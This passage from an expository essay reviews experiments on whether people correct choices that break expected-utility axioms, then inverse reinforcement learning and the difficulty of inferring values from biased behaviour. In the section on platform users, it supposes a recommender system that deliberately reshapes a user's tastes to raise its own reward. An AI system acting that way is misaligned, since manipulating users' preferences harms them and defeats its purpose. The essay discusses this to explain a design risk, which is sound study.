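| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
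| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | about 85% | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The last three columns are shares of the violations. In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule. The violation rates don't show which axioms are hardest to follow, because some axioms had four questions that could reveal a violation and branch independence had only one.

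Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. They broke the axioms they had selected 30% of the time and those they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they resolved a conflict between an axiom they had selected and their choices, they changed the choices far more often than they dropped the axiom.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people the opposite of each axiom, to check whether they were just agreeing with any rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, the computer would take Z over X. Only about one person in ten selected a given opposite. When people resolved a conflict by changing either their choices or their selection of the rule, but not both, they changed their choices in 79% of cases for the axioms and 36% for the opposites.

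This check gave a different result for independence, the axiom that matters most for the Allais pattern. In an online follow-up with 500 people, 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. When people's choices broke the rule they had selected, they changed those choices to fit it 31% of the time, whichever rule it was. If people will revise their gambles just as readily to fit a rule that makes no sense, their revisions towards independence don't show that they had found a mistake.

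In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They gave people equal weight however many violations they had committed, and asked whether revisions towards each axiom outnumbered revisions towards its opposite. They found a clear difference only for the menu rule and transitivity. They had little chance of finding one for consistency, because only 5% of people had selected the opposite rule. But people revised 79% of their consistency violations to fit the axiom and never dropped it, so these violations still look like mistakes.

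Bayle and colleagues then tested the menu rule on 451 new participants online. This time 78% selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both, even though the two require opposite choices. People who broke the menu rule after selecting it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The original laboratory data showed the same pattern, but there the rate for the menu rule was about 71%. People seem to see these violations as mistakes more often than chance would explain, but how often they correct them depends heavily on who takes part and how closely they pay attention.

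Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who break independence are probably rejecting it. They also suggest that people may not notice they have broken it, because mixtures of gambles are hard to think about. These explanations conflict, because breaking a principle without noticing isn't rejecting it. The laboratory data don't favour rejection, since people dropped independence in only 16% of cases and kept both independence and the choices that broke it in 47%.

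### Mistakes and deliberate violations

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom and then broken it, so their results couldn't include anyone who never accepted the axiom and broke it on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to include such people. They left out the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let participants review all their choices about an axiom together, including those that obeyed it.

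Herweg and colleagues' main results come from 237 people in Bonn, each tested on dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency, which gives 948 person-axiom pairs. They count a violation as a mistake if the person in the end selected the axiom and made choices that fit it, and as intentional if the person in the end did not select the axiom and still violated it.

| What the person did with the axiom | Cases | Share of all 948 |
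|---|---|---|
| Never broke it | 561 | 59% |
| Broke it by mistake | 73 | 8% |
| Broke it intentionally | 167 | 18% |
| Gave no clear answer | 147 | 16% |

Herweg and colleagues report that about 70% of the 240 clear violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Of the 237 participants, 26 never broke an axiom, 26 broke axioms only by mistake, 55 broke them only intentionally, and the other 130 fitted none of these groups. The paper's headline figure, that 52% of people reject the axioms, leaves out those 130. The 55 who broke axioms only intentionally are 23% of everyone tested.

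The label "intentional" also covers people who may not have rejected the axiom. In about seven in ten intentional cases, the person had not selected the axiom at the start and never changed her mind about it. She may have considered the axiom and rejected it. Or she may have left it unselected because she preferred to make her own choices or expected to follow it without help, and then not revised her answers.

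Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had selected the axiom at the start, and much of their disagreement with Herweg and colleagues comes from this choice. When Herweg and colleagues counted the same way, the share of violations classed as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. The first version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), reported that its findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. The revision qualifies this. On the narrower count, mistakes clearly outnumber intentional violations for dominance, but neither clearly outnumbers the other for the remaining three axioms.

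### Showing the same choice in two forms

An observer can also show someone a conflict without stating any axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and presented essentially the same choice in several forms. A student might choose between $150,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. Later she might see this choice again as part of a larger diagram, with greyed-out branches for events that could have happened earlier but didn't.

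If a student's answers to two questions differed, both appeared on one screen. She said whether it made sense to make the same choice in both questions or different choices, and she could change one answer, both or neither. If her choices formed a cycle, she could rank the options or decline to. Benjamin and colleagues took students through their conflicts twice in each session, and 237 students came back two to four weeks later to repeat the procedure.

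Among the students who came back, 22.4% of the possible mismatches between forms occurred in their first choices and 8.4% in their final ones. The share of possible cycles that occurred fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. On average, the students did not become noticeably bolder or more cautious. Benjamin and colleagues treat the revised choices as closer to what the students would prefer if they had thought it through and made no errors. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, because moving part of the way towards ideal conditions need not bring a person closer to her ideal answer. Repeating the procedure gave them a partial check, and they saw no sign that students reversed direction as they went on.

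The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study accepted more of expected utility theory than Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for independence would suggest. One likely reason is that the study broke independence into six simpler axioms, which made each conflict easier to understand. One axiom requires only that people treat a half chance of a half chance as a one-in-four chance. But someone can accept each axiom and still reject what they imply together, and the students never had to confront the Allais choices themselves.

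For one of the six, the students' mismatches did not become rarer. The only difference in that case was whether the diagram included what might have happened. The disappointed Allais chooser also says she cares about what might have happened, so this result gives her defence some support. The students may have been reporting a value that the axiom leaves out.

### What else can produce a revision

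A participant may revise to please the experimenter. The risk was probably greatest in 1968, when Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed people's violations with them in person before letting them choose again. Later experimenters used neutral wording and gave people several ways to respond. Nielsen and Rehbeck also reasoned that people would feel less pressure from a rule they had selected themselves. They included opposite rules to test for blind agreement, but Herweg and colleagues object that sensible rules look better next to absurd ones. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, which left out the absurd rules, 40% of participants selected branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The gap was much smaller for dominance, at 83% against 90%. The two experiments also differed in wording and participants, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

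Paying participants according to their choices doesn't entirely remove the pressure to agree with the experimenter. If a participant barely cares which of two gambles she gets, she loses almost nothing by agreeing. Benjamin and colleagues didn't tie payments to choices, because they couldn't pay students a retirement income. They acknowledge that any attempt to help people see how they have broken an axiom involves some of this pressure.

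An axiom can also sound better in the abstract than in use. A diagram of coloured circles doesn't show why anyone would want an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that they can't tell whether someone who declined a rule disagreed with it or misunderstood it, and the same doubt applies to people who selected one. Humphrey and Kruse avoided the problem by arguing about the actual gambles, and Benjamin and colleagues avoided it by using rules simple enough to need no explanation. Herweg and colleagues kept the diagrams but added worked examples, and displayed the gambles so that people could see a reason to break the rule.

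Some revisions reach consistency by luck. Consider again the woman whose noisy choices produced the common-ratio effect, and who takes the safer option 90% of the time in one pair and 60% in the other. Suppose an observer catches her in a conflict and she simply chooses again, with the same errors and no thought about the axiom. Her new choices will agree with a probability of

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

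So 58% of her conflicts would disappear without any reflection. If the observer only shows her the conflicts, random changes can make her look more consistent but never less.

The remedy is to let people revise choices that already agree. If the woman chose again from a consistent pair, she would create a conflict 42% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues mixed in such pairs about half the time, and found that students revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the others. Random changes can't explain a gap that large, but it could still come from students assuming they ought to fix any mismatch on the screen. Herweg and colleagues also let people revise consistent choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't, because they feared that the extra questions would tire people out, so they rely mainly on the comparison with the opposite rules to guard against luck.

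The result also depends on how the experimenter displays the gambles. Herweg and colleagues tested dominance with choices like this one, where each column gives the chance of drawing that kind of ticket.

| Gamble | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. Someone who chooses the first and draws a ticket from the last column wins nothing, and knows that she would have won €30 with the second. When participants could see how the prizes lined up, 52% chose the dominated gamble at least once in two such choices. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and chances, and none chose the dominated gamble.

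The lists made the better gamble obvious and hid the possible regret, while the table did the reverse. An observer who uses only one display may therefore be deciding in advance which consideration will determine her choice. He can show her both and ask which one includes what she cares about.

### Reading the three outcomes

If a person changes her choices after seeing that they conflict, the observer has some evidence that the original ones were mistakes by her own standards. The evidence is stronger if she doesn't change the choices that were already consistent, gives the same answer when the options are displayed differently, and still agrees with her revision weeks later. The observer should also record which choice she changed, because someone who resolves the Allais conflict by switching to B ends up with a different attitude to risk from someone who switches to C.

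He should also ask how strongly she held the original preference. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the conflicting choices had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to follow the rule. Someone like this may be using the rule to break ties. Her new choices are a reasonable guide to what she wants done, but they don't show that she had that ranking before anyone asked.

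People also don't always think carefully before revising. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the independence axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores did the two about equally often. People who changed their choices to fit the axiom also responded faster (28 seconds) than those who dropped it (41 seconds). They may have been surer of their answer or going along with the rule.

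If she drops the axiom, the observer should ask her why. She may name something his description left out, such as regret, and a fuller description might remove the conflict. Or she may have misunderstood the axiom when she accepted it. If she understands it and still prefers her choices, he can't claim to be following her own standards when he uses the axiom to correct her choices.

The third outcome, keeping both, is the hardest to interpret, and it was the most common one for the independence axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Some people were probably tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. But in a version that charged people $1 for not using a rule, which led to more conflicts per person, the share rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. Others may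 accept a rule in general but allow exceptions, which the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler consider a natural position.

The observer can separate these explanations by returning on another day with a single conflict and asking her to explain the rule in her own words. If she understands it and still keeps both preferences, that doesn't by itself make her irrational, but he will need other evidence to tell which ranking is hers.

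## Inferring values from choices with a model of the mistakes

If a person understands a rule, keeps both of her conflicting preferences and can't say which matters more, an observer can try to infer what she values from her behavior. This requires a model of how her values lead to her choices, including the mistakes she tends to make.

Computer scientists call the task of inferring values from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a numerical description of what a machine should value, and the machine learns to earn as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer looks for the reward function behind someone's behaviour. The observer connects the two with a planner, the process, including any biases, that turns a person's values into actions. In the early algorithms that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell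 published in 2000, the planner always chooses the actions that best serve the person's values.

### Choices with random errors

Few people are that reliable, so researchers usually assume that a person is noisily rational. She picks better options more often than worse ones, and the worse a mistake would be, the less often she makes it. If U(x) and U(y) are the values of two options, she picks x with probability

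P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(U(x) − U(y))))

The number α measures how reliably she picks the better option. When α is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she hardly ever picks the worse one.

Suppose she eats at a café on three days out of four and at a doughnut shop on the fourth. The formula then gives α(U(café) − U(doughnuts)) ≈ 1.1. If the observer assumes α is 1, he infers that the café's utility is higher by 1.1, and if he assumes α is 2, he infers that it is higher by 0.55. With more restaurants, a wrong guess about α scales every utility gap by the same factor, so it doesn't change the inferred ranking of the restaurants or of gambles between them.

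A method that allows only for random errors fails when a person's errors all go the same way. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. If her smoking were a random error, she would sometimes not smoke, so an observer using this method will conclude that she prefers smoking to not smoking. He will become more confident with each day he watches her smoke.

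### Rewards that look better up close

A common error of this kind involves time. Suppose a woman can have a small reward on day 5 or a large one on day 7. On day 0 she chooses the large one, but she is free to change her mind, and on day 5 she takes the small one.

She can't be discounting exponentially, which means reducing a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. The extra two days would then cost the large reward the same share of its value on day 0 as on day 5. Psychologists often explain such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward R that is D days away has a present value of

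R / (1 + kD)

where k measures how steeply she discounts. Call the small reward S and the large one L. Her choice on day 0 means that

L / (1 + 7k) > S / (1 + 5k)

On day 5 the small reward is available at once and the large one is two days away, so

S > L / (1 + 2k)

Together, these conditions put L/S between (1 + 7k)/(1 + 5k) and 1 + 2k.

| Assumed k | The large reward is worth at least | and at most |
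|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 times the small one | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.29 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.33 times | 3 times |

Three observers who see the same choices can infer different values. One who assumes that k is 0.1 will think she only slightly prefers the large reward, while one who assumes that k is 1 may think it is worth nearly three times as much to her as the small one. One who allows for noise but not for discounting will conclude that she values the two rewards about equally, because she chose each once.

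More choices would let the observer infer both her bias and her values. Suppose she is undecided between the rewards on day 4, and would be undecided on day 3 if the large reward were moved to day 8. Then L/S must equal both (1 + 3k)/(1 + k) and (1 + 5k)/(1 + 2k). The only positive k that satisfies both is 1, so the large reward is worth exactly twice the small one.

But he could do so only because he assumed the formula and decided that she really wants R, not its discounted value. Someone else might say that caring more about rewards that are close at hand is one of her values, in which case she made no mistake on day 5. No further choice between dated rewards can settle this, because both readings predict the same choices.

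If the observer does have the right model, a person's irrationality can help him infer her values. With k at 1, he can infer from her reversal that the ratio is between 1.33 and 3. If she had taken the large reward both times, he would know only that the ratio was above 3. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argue more generally that an irrational person can reveal more about her values than a rational one, if her irrationality is modelled correctly.

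### Inferring beliefs, biases and values together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's values and biases together. In its examples, simulated people walk around a grid of streets containing two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting on arrival even if its total reward is low.

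Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she discounts hyperbolically but expects to stick to her plans. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts her own future choices. She knows she would give in at the doughnut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

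The program considers many possible people, each defined by five things:

- what she believes about the restaurants, such as whether the noodle shop is open
- how much she values each restaurant
- whether she discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated
- how steeply she discounts
- how noisy her choices are.

The program starts by treating every value within a fixed range as equally likely. It then calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed route, and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards those more likely to take it.

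The program infers from Alice's route that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut. Beth's route is more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, because she could have been on her way there. If the program assumes she was confident the shop was open, it infers that she likes noodles. If it assumes she knew the shop was closed, it can't infer from her route whether she likes them.

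In another example, the same person visits the doughnut shop twice and once takes Beth's detour to the café. Counting visits suggests she prefers doughnuts, and so does a version of the program without time inconsistency. The full program puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, because someone who liked doughnuts better would have had no reason to take the detour.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, people who had not seen that evidence explained the routes in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. Their three most common kinds of explanation matched the program's top three, and false beliefs and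 plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency for both people and program.

In the last experiment, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought that the walker with two doughnut visits preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but 54% is too close to an even split to show that people lean towards the café. The result does suggest that many of them were not just counting visits.

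A program can also agree with human judges and still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs another standard. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants split small payoffs between themselves and another player, and predicted how other people would split them. Bayesian updating fitted the predictions better than any non-Bayesian alternative Stanley and colleagues tried. But participants started out expecting others to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the choices showed the opposite. A program that copies human judges may copy errors like this one.

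### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues told their program which biases to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that help. Their observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so he can predict her perfectly. He only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

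A one-line proof shows that any reward function fits any policy. The observer can pair any reward function with a planner that produces the smoker's actual behaviour no matter what she values. She might care only about her health, or only about the number of pigeons in the park, if her planner makes her smoke regardless.

That planner is implausible, but nothing the observer has seen rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate planner-reward pairs that fit any policy.

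| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever she values | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and smokes anyway. |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, including smoking. |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. |

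A fourth pair is more dangerous because it looks less silly. It reverses the sign of every reward in the true reward function, and changes the true planner so that it reverses the signs back before acting. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. If the smoker wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to temptation, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to be ill and usually fails. A machine that accepted this pair would work against everything she wants.

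A machine that can't rule out any reward function could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

More data can't solve the problem, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't solve it either, because her answers are part of her behaviour, and any set of values could produce them with a suitable planner. Her answers become evidence of her values only if he assumes that what people say about their values is usually true.

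### Whether simpler explanations are better

Many theories can fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would help the observer choose among the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the same behaviour. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

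Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. Turning the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs also takes very little extra code, so those pairs are about as short as any fitting pair can be.

Suppose the policy takes a million bits to write out, and each conversion takes at most 100. Then every pair that fits the policy takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100. If a realistic account of her values and biases took 1,010,000 bits, an observer who halved a theory's probability for each extra bit would give that account almost no probability.

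Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that any reward function fits any policy and that the three degenerate pairs always fit, but their results about length hold only in a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express the conversions in short programs. Under the same condition, the reversed pair is about as short as the true one. No one has settled what counts as reasonable. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair had a one-character name, but ordinary programming languages seem to meet the condition.

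The claim that the realistic pair is much longer than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account would have to give the exact size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that views about what is rational differ between cultures, and that one person's views change over time. A particular verdict on someone's rationality therefore contains information that her behaviour doesn't. They also point out that nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to values, although many have tried.

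The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because a preference for simplicity won't pick out the true pair either way. If the conjecture is true, the preference leads the observer to the wrong answer. If it is false, the true pair may be as short as any other, but the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair will be about equally short.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could build others by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

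### Supplying the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which choices are mistakes or which values are plausible. The observer cannot get this from observed behaviour alone. People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Evans and colleagues relied on them too. Their program allowed for someone who gives in to temptation, but not for someone who always does the opposite of what she wants, which is partly why its conclusions about Alice were sensible. Armstrong has since proposed taking some of these assumptions from a person's higher-order preferences, such as wanting not to want to smoke.

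The observer could also look at how the person makes her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a different Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only to one unlikely hand, and she calls Bob's bet even though he has been betting very confidently. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, he would first have to work out what in her brain represents the cards and what represents Bob's manner, which takes further assumptions.

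In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues explored whether a program could learn the planner instead of being given one. The program can start from a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjust it until it fits the person's behaviour. This excludes the reversed pair, because someone who always does the opposite of what she wants is about as far from rational as possible. The program can also learn the planner from tasks where it already knows the reward function. Each method needs a normative assumption, either that people are nearly rational or that the reward functions used in training are correct.

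More recent work has mostly developed the training approach. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the explicit model of biases and learns to predict reward functions directly from examples of behaviour, however poor. *GRAIL* (2026) infers which goal an agent is heading for by learning to imitate how agents behave, including their habits. In one test, each goal had several equally short routes, and the agents habitually favoured some of them. GRAIL identified the goal every time, while a method that scored each step only by its value could not tell the goals apart.

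In a simulation, the researcher knows what the agents value because he chose their values, but for real people, someone has to label what each person in the training examples valued, and the program will inherit any errors in those labels. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) presents a method for recovering biases in what simulated agents pay attention to, but the method assumes that the observer already knows the agents' reward function. The paper leaves inferring the biases and the reward function together to later work.

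### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human mistakes will be exactly right. This wouldn't matter much if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied when that is true, beginning with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

A wrong guess about noise does no harm, as in the café example, but a wrong discount rate can do a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an observer who assumes any exponential rate other than the true one, however close, can infer a reward function that has almost nothing in common with the real one. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors in the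 assumed rate are likely.

The trouble comes from large burdens and benefits that nearly cancel. Suppose a woman gives next year's benefits 95% of the weight of this year's. The effort of taking a course would be a burden of 945 now, and the course would bring a benefit of 1,000 next year, so she favours taking it by 950 − 945 = 5. An observer knows the size of the benefit, and can tell from how often she takes such courses that she favours them by 5. If he assumes a weight of 96%, he will infer that the burden is 960 − 5 = 955.

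Suppose a machine could spare her the effort by giving up something she values at 950. Using the observer's figure, it would make the exchange, even though the effort costs her only 945. The observer's error is about 1% of the cost, but twice the margin by which she chose to take the course. The error can be larger when the amounts that cancel are larger.

These worst-case results show that an observer can't guarantee a good answer, but they don't show that he will usually get a bad one. Skalse and Abate suggest that he might avoid the worst cases by considering only some reward functions, as long as the true one is among them. Choosing which functions to consider would be another normative assumption.

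An observer can also find a bias that isn't there. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) describes a simulated learner that is unbiased because it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Psychologists often study how people learn from feedback with a model that measures separately how strongly they react to different kinds of outcome, such as good and bad news. When this model is fitted to the unbiased learner, the learner appears to pay too much attention to good news and to evidence for what it already believes, the same biases that researchers have reported in people. This happens because the model assumes that the strength of each reaction stays the same over time, but a Bayesian learner changes its beliefs less as its evidence builds up. An observer who corrected for these biases in a real person might therefore remove something the person got right.

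Even a correct planner may leave too much open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1 to a woman, exercising is worth −16 and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. She discounts hyperbolically, with k at 1. Before she buys, the plan to join and exercise is worth

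−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home after all. That is what she does if she is naive. If she were sophisticated she would never join, and if she were able to stick to her first plan she would join and exercise.

Now take another naive woman, who discounts in the same way. She enjoys owning a membership, which is worth 1 to her, while exercising is worth −1 and brings her no benefit. Like the first woman, she prefers joining to going home by 1, and going home to exercising by 1. Even if both women choose partly at random, they will make each choice at the same rate, so an observer could watch them at the gym for years without telling them apart. But someone who regards their impatience as a mistake should encourage the first woman to exercise, because exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14 to her without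 discounting, and leave the second alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting of limited length if the observer wants to base advice on a different discount rate from the one people act on. Their result applies when the observer watches someone in a single setting. The observer could tell the two women apart by changing the setting, for example by offering each of them the health benefits without the exercise and seeing what she would give up for them.

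### What platform users want

Recommendation systems face this problem on a large scale, because they infer what people want from what they click. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people can click only on what the system shows them, and that seeing it may change what they like. The system's predictions may improve because it has learned about its users or because it has made them more predictable.

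Armstrong and Mindermann show why a system built to satisfy people's preferences might change those preferences on purpose. Suppose a system can earn 10 by serving a woman's present tastes. It could also give her new tastes that are very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 500 if the new tastes counted as what she really wants, and 8 by her old ones. Even if it gives the new tastes only a 1% chance of counting, changing her has an expected value of

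0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.92

so the system would do it. To avoid this, its designers have to exclude preferences that the system created itself, which is a normative assumption about which of her preferences count.

Recent papers model particular reasons why engagement can be a misleading guide to what users value. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user decides rationally whether to open a recommendation, but impulse determines how long she stays. Under this model, what she opens is evidence of what she values but how long she stays is not, so a platform that maximises viewing time is learning from the wrong behaviour. A user who understands this can try to train the algorithm through what she opens, but only if she cares enough about future recommendations to give up some enjoyment now. People don't always open things for good reasons, so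 this distinction is probably too neat, but a platform can test it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with users who don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service may watch several horror films to find out whether she enjoys them. If a system assumes that she is already choosing as well as she can, it will mistake her experiments for preferences. The paper instead models the user as learning from experience what she enjoys, while the system learns it by observing only her choices.

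Developers of language models have a similar problem when they train on people's ratings of answers. They can assume a lower α for ratings that are likely to be biased, to give those ratings less influence. Earlier methods set α for a whole type of question or feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this also discounts raters who avoided the bias, and adjusts α for each response instead. Developers still have to decide which responses show a bias, and they can't do that from the ratings alone.

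### Evidence that a chooser misunderstood

An observer may not need a complete model of someone's mistakes. If he can show that she misunderstood her options when making a particular choice, he can set that choice aside and rely on the others. Doing so also requires a normative assumption, but a modest one, because most people would agree that a choice is weak evidence of someone's values if she was wrong about what she was choosing.

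Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues tested this method and two others in experiments with more than 4,000 people (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026). They call a choice improvable if a helper with the same information and aims as the person would have chosen differently. They prefer this word to "mistake" because a shortcut that saves effort can be sensible even if it leads to a worse choice.

In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. For example, a person might choose between a certain $23 and an 80% chance of $30, or between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. To check that people understood each bag, the researchers asked them to fill in a table of its chances and prizes. When people did so just before choosing, 11% of the tables contained an error.

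Misunderstanding did not explain the usual departures from expected utility. The common-ratio effect was larger when people had filled in the tables correctly. The share choosing the safer option was then 15 percentage points higher in the first kind of pair than in the second, compared with 8 points when people had made errors. People who understood their options also chose a certain option more often, 75% of the time compared with 67% for the others.

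But the tables don't catch every error. Bernheim and colleagues also used riskless versions of the same tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount and people had to work out which bag paid more. People chose the smaller payment in 11% of these tasks, and about a quarter of those errors came from people whose tables were correct. Some of these people may have distrusted their arithmetic and picked the option that needed none. The tables probably miss more errors in the risky tasks, which are harder to understand. An error in the table is therefore a good reason to set a choice aside, but a choice may not reflect what the person wants even when the table is correct.

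The second method uses people's stated confidence in their choices. If someone says she is unsure about a choice, the observer treats it as a possible mistake. When Bernheim and colleagues excluded choices in which people rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, the common-ratio effect became stronger. Among the low-confidence choices, the effect reversed.

But people have many reasons for being unsure. In a follow-up, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they had been less than fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble. A top-rated reason suggested a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, for only 22%. An observer who excludes low-confidence choices may therefore exclude evidence of people's willingness to take risks.

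The third method, which Oprea used with his mirrors, is to look for the same pattern in tasks without risk. When people filled in the tables only after making all their choices, the common-ratio effect was 17 points in the risky tasks and its counterpart was 14 points in the riskless ones. By Oprea's reasoning, both patterns are mistakes, but the confidence ratings suggest the opposite.

Bernheim and colleagues found that this similarity came mostly from people who hadn't realised that the riskless tasks were riskless. People who treat a riskless task as a gamble will show the same attitude to risk in both kinds of task. When people filled in the tables before choosing, the pattern became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed as strong in the risky ones. This supports the critics of Oprea's interpretation, though Bernheim and colleagues used different tasks from his.

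They also argue that no observer can prove that someone has the wrong aims. A person who drinks a lot of sugary drinks may not know how they affect her health, and an observer can find out by asking her. If she knows all the risks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, he has no other facts to correct her with.

The woman who chose the large reward on day 0 and the small one on day 5 may have understood both rewards and both dates. The observer can ask her on day 0 whether she expects to wait. If she says yes, she is wrong about her own future behaviour, and a plan that depends on that belief is poor evidence of what she would do if she knew better. Correcting the belief would make her sophisticated, but she would still prefer the large reward on day 0 and the small one on day 5. The correction therefore doesn't show which preference the observer should follow.

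## Finding the consistent ranking closest to the choices

An observer who has no model of a person's mistakes, and no way to tell which of two conflicting preferences to follow, can still look for the consistent ranking that best fits her choices. This ranking agrees with as many of her choices as any consistent ranking can, but it doesn't explain why she sometimes chose against it.

### Counting the contradictions

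Suppose a woman chooses ten times between each pair of the options x, y and z. She takes x over y nine times, y over z eight times and z over x six times, so her majority choices form a cycle. A mixture of moods can't produce these shares, because 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.3, and the triangle inequality limits this sum to 1. Without ties, the options can be ranked in six ways, and the observer can count how many of her 30 choices each ranking contradicts.

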